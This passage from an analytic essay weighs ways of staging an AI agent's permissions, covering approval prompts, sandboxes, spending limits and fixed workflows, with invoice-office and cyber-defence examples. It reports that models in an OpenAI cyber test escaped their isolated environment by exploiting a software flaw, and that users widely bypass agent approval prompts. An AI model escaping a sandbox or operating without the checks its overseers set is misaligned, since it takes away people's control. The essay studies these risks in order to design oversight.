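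| Measure | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times the baseline |
| Number of people reviewing | Baseline | 1.5 times the baseline |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore doubled. By these figures, the number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39), so the reviewers were still doing careful work. But the code grew much faster, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment.

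Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell only because more of them skipped careful review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which could mean that much of the earlier review had caught little. He and colleagues are more cautious, because counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects and incidents. They studied one company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to start using the tools. Because the company adopted coding tools rather than a staged scheme, the study shows how review capacity can run out, but not what staging would have prevented.

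Other evidence suggests that the pressure is common. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no detectable AI involvement, so reviewers may be spreading their attention more thinly over everything. AI-written pull requests were less likely to receive a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

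In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers used AI to decide which changes to concentrate on, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. This saves time, but if the AI ranks a dangerous change as routine, the reviewer may never open it.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. An invoice office that expects to grow from 200 to 1,000 invoices should likewise decide in advance which invoices may skip it. Otherwise the clerk will make that decision under pressure, probably by approving whichever invoices are next in the queue at the end of the day without reviewing them.

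### What users do with approval prompts

Anthropic's February study shows how people change their supervision with experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

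Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence that someone has caught a mistake. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred.

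The shift may also be specific to software, where people can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in finance, law or medicine may take much more effort. A clerk who monitors payments can't test whether a supplier delivered the goods.

Users also get around prompts, and a check they have switched off gives no protection, even if the company staged the agent's rights carefully. In its August article on auto mode, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The figure combines a drastic step with a fairly mild one, so it doesn't mean most users had removed every limit. But the share of users with a standing rule that allows shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At Gusto, a payroll software company, frequent prompts were pushing engineers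 towards skipping the checks entirely.

Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode, in which a model checks actions instead of the user, produce about 25% more pull requests. This figure compares customers on its business plans and doesn't appear to come from a randomised trial, so people who adopt auto mode may already be more productive or have tighter deadlines. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. If both figures are roughly right, removing most of the stops increased output far less than it lengthened the runs, so waiting for approval was probably not the main limit on these developers' work.

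More output also means more to review. A clerk who already spends 6 hours 40 minutes a day reviewing 200 invoices would need 8 hours 20 minutes to review 25% more.

### An older dispute about tools and agents

People argued over whether AI should advise or act long before language models could do office work. Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the charity for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the two steps, so they could build a very capable AI and leave out the part that acts.

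He also described something close to staging. A tool might need to collect more data, which is itself an action. At first, people would review its proposals for doing so. Once particular review steps had clearly worked as intended, programmers could remove them, one area at a time.

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that competition would favour AI that acts. When engineers speed up every other part of a process, the slowest step determines how long the whole takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. Gwern also cited chess played by teams of people and computers. The people once helped a lot by choosing among the computer's suggested moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

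Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to examine and which experiment to run will learn more than one that receives a fixed dataset. An agent can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

These arguments are weaker against the read, compile and suggest ordering than against a strict tool. An invoice agent that can't make payments can still choose which records to open, which gives it most of the benefit of looking for its own evidence. The claim that an agent can always decline to act depends on the agent having learned when to decline. A new agent hasn't yet shown that it has, and a suggestion period is one way to find out.

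Karnofsky had anticipated the argument from competition. He replied that anyone who released a powerful agent to win a race would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the right response was to stop them through security measures. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents.

Current practice is changing in the direction Gwern describes. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Even *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book that warns against superhuman AI, says that companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review partly replaced human review within months, which is broadly consistent with the argument about the slowest step.

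But the change is uneven. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Some heavy users also go back to approving actions themselves when more is at stake. In Vorwerck's article, the Nuro engineer reviews each comment the agent drafts on a colleague's code, and an engineer at Gusto checks every tool call that touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent send messages to other people without approval. All three describe these exceptions to auto mode even though Anthropic chose them as customers to promote it. They keep something like Karnofsky's tool for a few kinds of action and use an agent for the rest.

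### Four other orders for the invoice office

The office could give the agent full rights from the first day in an isolated copy of the accounts with a simulated bank. The agent then never waits for approval, and the office sees how it acts as well as what it suggests. This is more useful when the office can use the results outside the copy. After one review, a maintainer can merge a program that an agent wrote in isolation, but if an agent only simulates payments, the clerk still has to do all the real work.

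Copying the accounts also copies the private data in them, so the agent needs the same reading limits as before. Isolation can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes how the models in OpenAI's July cyber test reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software OpenAI was running. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for that test. An invoice agent is much less likely to attempt this, but the office should still keep real bank credentials out of the copy.

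Another order is to allow reversible actions first. The agent may do anything the office can undo fully, quickly and at low cost, and asks about everything else. This could remove most requests for approval in some kinds of work. In Anthropic's February sample of almost a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would approve 8 calls out of 1,000. An AI model classified the calls from their context, so the true share could be different.

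The invoice office would gain much less. If the agent makes ten lookups and one payment for each invoice, payments are only 9% of its tool calls, but each one needs the clerk, who still has 200 decisions a day. Reversible actions can also have lasting effects. Anyone can lift a mistaken hold on an invoice, but the early-payment discount may have expired by then. The office would gain more by making payments reversible for a few hours, if its bank allows that.

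The office could let the agent pay invoices under 50 euros from the first day, up to 1,500 euros a day in total. If 50 of the 200 invoices are that small, the clerk's daily review falls from 6 hours 40 minutes to 5 hours. At a 2% error rate, the earlier formula gives an expected loss of 1 euro on a 50-euro invoice, less than the 2 euros the clerk's review costs.

A spending limit helps even if the office has misjudged the agent. If someone checks the payments every five working days, at most 7,500 euros can be paid wrongly before a check. If nobody checks for 40 working days, that rises to 60,000 euros, so even a small daily limit needs regular checks. The limit also covers only money, so an agent with a 50-euro limit can still reveal a supplier's prices.

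*How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) recommends a fixed workflow, designed as if AI didn't exist, with a model added only for steps that require understanding language. In its example, a law firm's contract review, ordinary software identifies the type of contract, and the model extracts particular clauses into fixed fields. Software then uses rules to compare the clauses with the firm's policy, calling the model again where necessary. The model drafts a summary, which a lawyer edits and approves.

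In the invoice office, the model would read the supplier, order number, quantity and amount from each invoice. An ordinary program would then compare them with the order, check that the company hadn't already paid the invoice, and pay it if everything matched. The model never chooses a tool, so this system isn't an AI agent in the sense used here, and nobody has to decide when to give the model payment rights. If 160 of the 200 invoices match exactly, the clerk handles the other 40 in 1 hour 20 minutes.

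Bulycheva and Schmedders argue that such a process is cheaper to run and easier to audit because the number of model calls is predictable and each has a known purpose, but they don't measure this against an agent. A fixed workflow takes time to build and handles only the cases its designers expected. If a supplier combines three orders on one invoice, the workflow will probably pass it to the clerk. An agent could help with those invoices by searching the records and suggesting an explanation, while the workflow pays the routine ones.

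The table compares these arrangements with suggesting first, using the same invented figures.

| Starting arrangement | Clerk's daily review | What mainly limits the damage | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest first | 6 h 40 min | The clerk's attention | Mistakes are costly or permanent, and volume is low enough for real review |
| Full rights in a copy | No saving on live invoices | Separation from live systems | People can check the finished result and move it out of the copy |
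| Reversible actions first | 6 h 40 min while payments are final | A tested way to undo each action | Most of the useful actions are reversible, and someone notices mistakes quickly |
| Small spending limits | 5 h | The limit and regular checks | Many small cases, with harm that money can measure |
| Fixed workflow | 1 h 20 min | Rules in an ordinary program | The work is repetitive and someone can write down the rules |

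On these figures, the fixed workflow saves the most time, but that depends heavily on 160 invoices matching. If only 60 matched, the clerk would have 140 left and need 4 hours 40 minutes. The office could use last month's invoices to measure the share of invoices that match before deciding whether to build anything.

### Cyber defence

Waiting is more dangerous during a cyberattack, because an intruder can copy files or steal more passwords while a defending agent's proposal waits for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate thinks agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but it still recommends deploying them gradually, with human approval for high-impact actions.

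That advice leaves a company to work out which defensive actions can wait. Suppose *q* is the chance that an alert is a real attack, *D* is the extra damage if the agent waits for a person, and *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the person would always reach the right decision, acting at once is cheaper when

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*F*

which means that *q* must exceed *F*/(*D* + *F*). With invented figures, suppose that a 15-minute wait adds 20,000 euros to the damage from a real attack.

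| Defensive action | Cost of a false alarm | Chance of a real attack above which the agent should act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one laptop | €60 | 0.3% |
| Shut down the payment system | €50,000 | 71% |

The agent should therefore disconnect the laptop and then tell someone, even if nearly every alert is false. It should ask before shutting down the payment system unless the evidence is strong. A good record alone wouldn't justify treating both actions the same way. The formula also overestimates the person's judgment, because someone woken at 3 a.m. may make the wrong decision after the wait.

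Attackers can also exploit a fast response. If they learn that the agent locks any account after ten failed logins, they can lock out the whole finance department by deliberately entering wrong passwords. A limit on how many accounts the agent may lock in an hour would contain the damage, provided someone on call can unlock them. The company also shouldn't let the agent delete files or logs in an emergency, because investigators may need them and a disconnected computer is usually harmless until morning.

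A suggestion period is still of some use here, but it doesn't have to take place during live attacks. The company can replay last year's alerts and compare the agent's proposed responses with what investigators eventually found. This takes days and shows how often the agent would have disconnected a healthy laptop. It can't show how the agent would respond to a new kind of attack, so it makes sense to grant the low-risk, reversible actions first and keep a person responsible for shutting down anything the business depends on.
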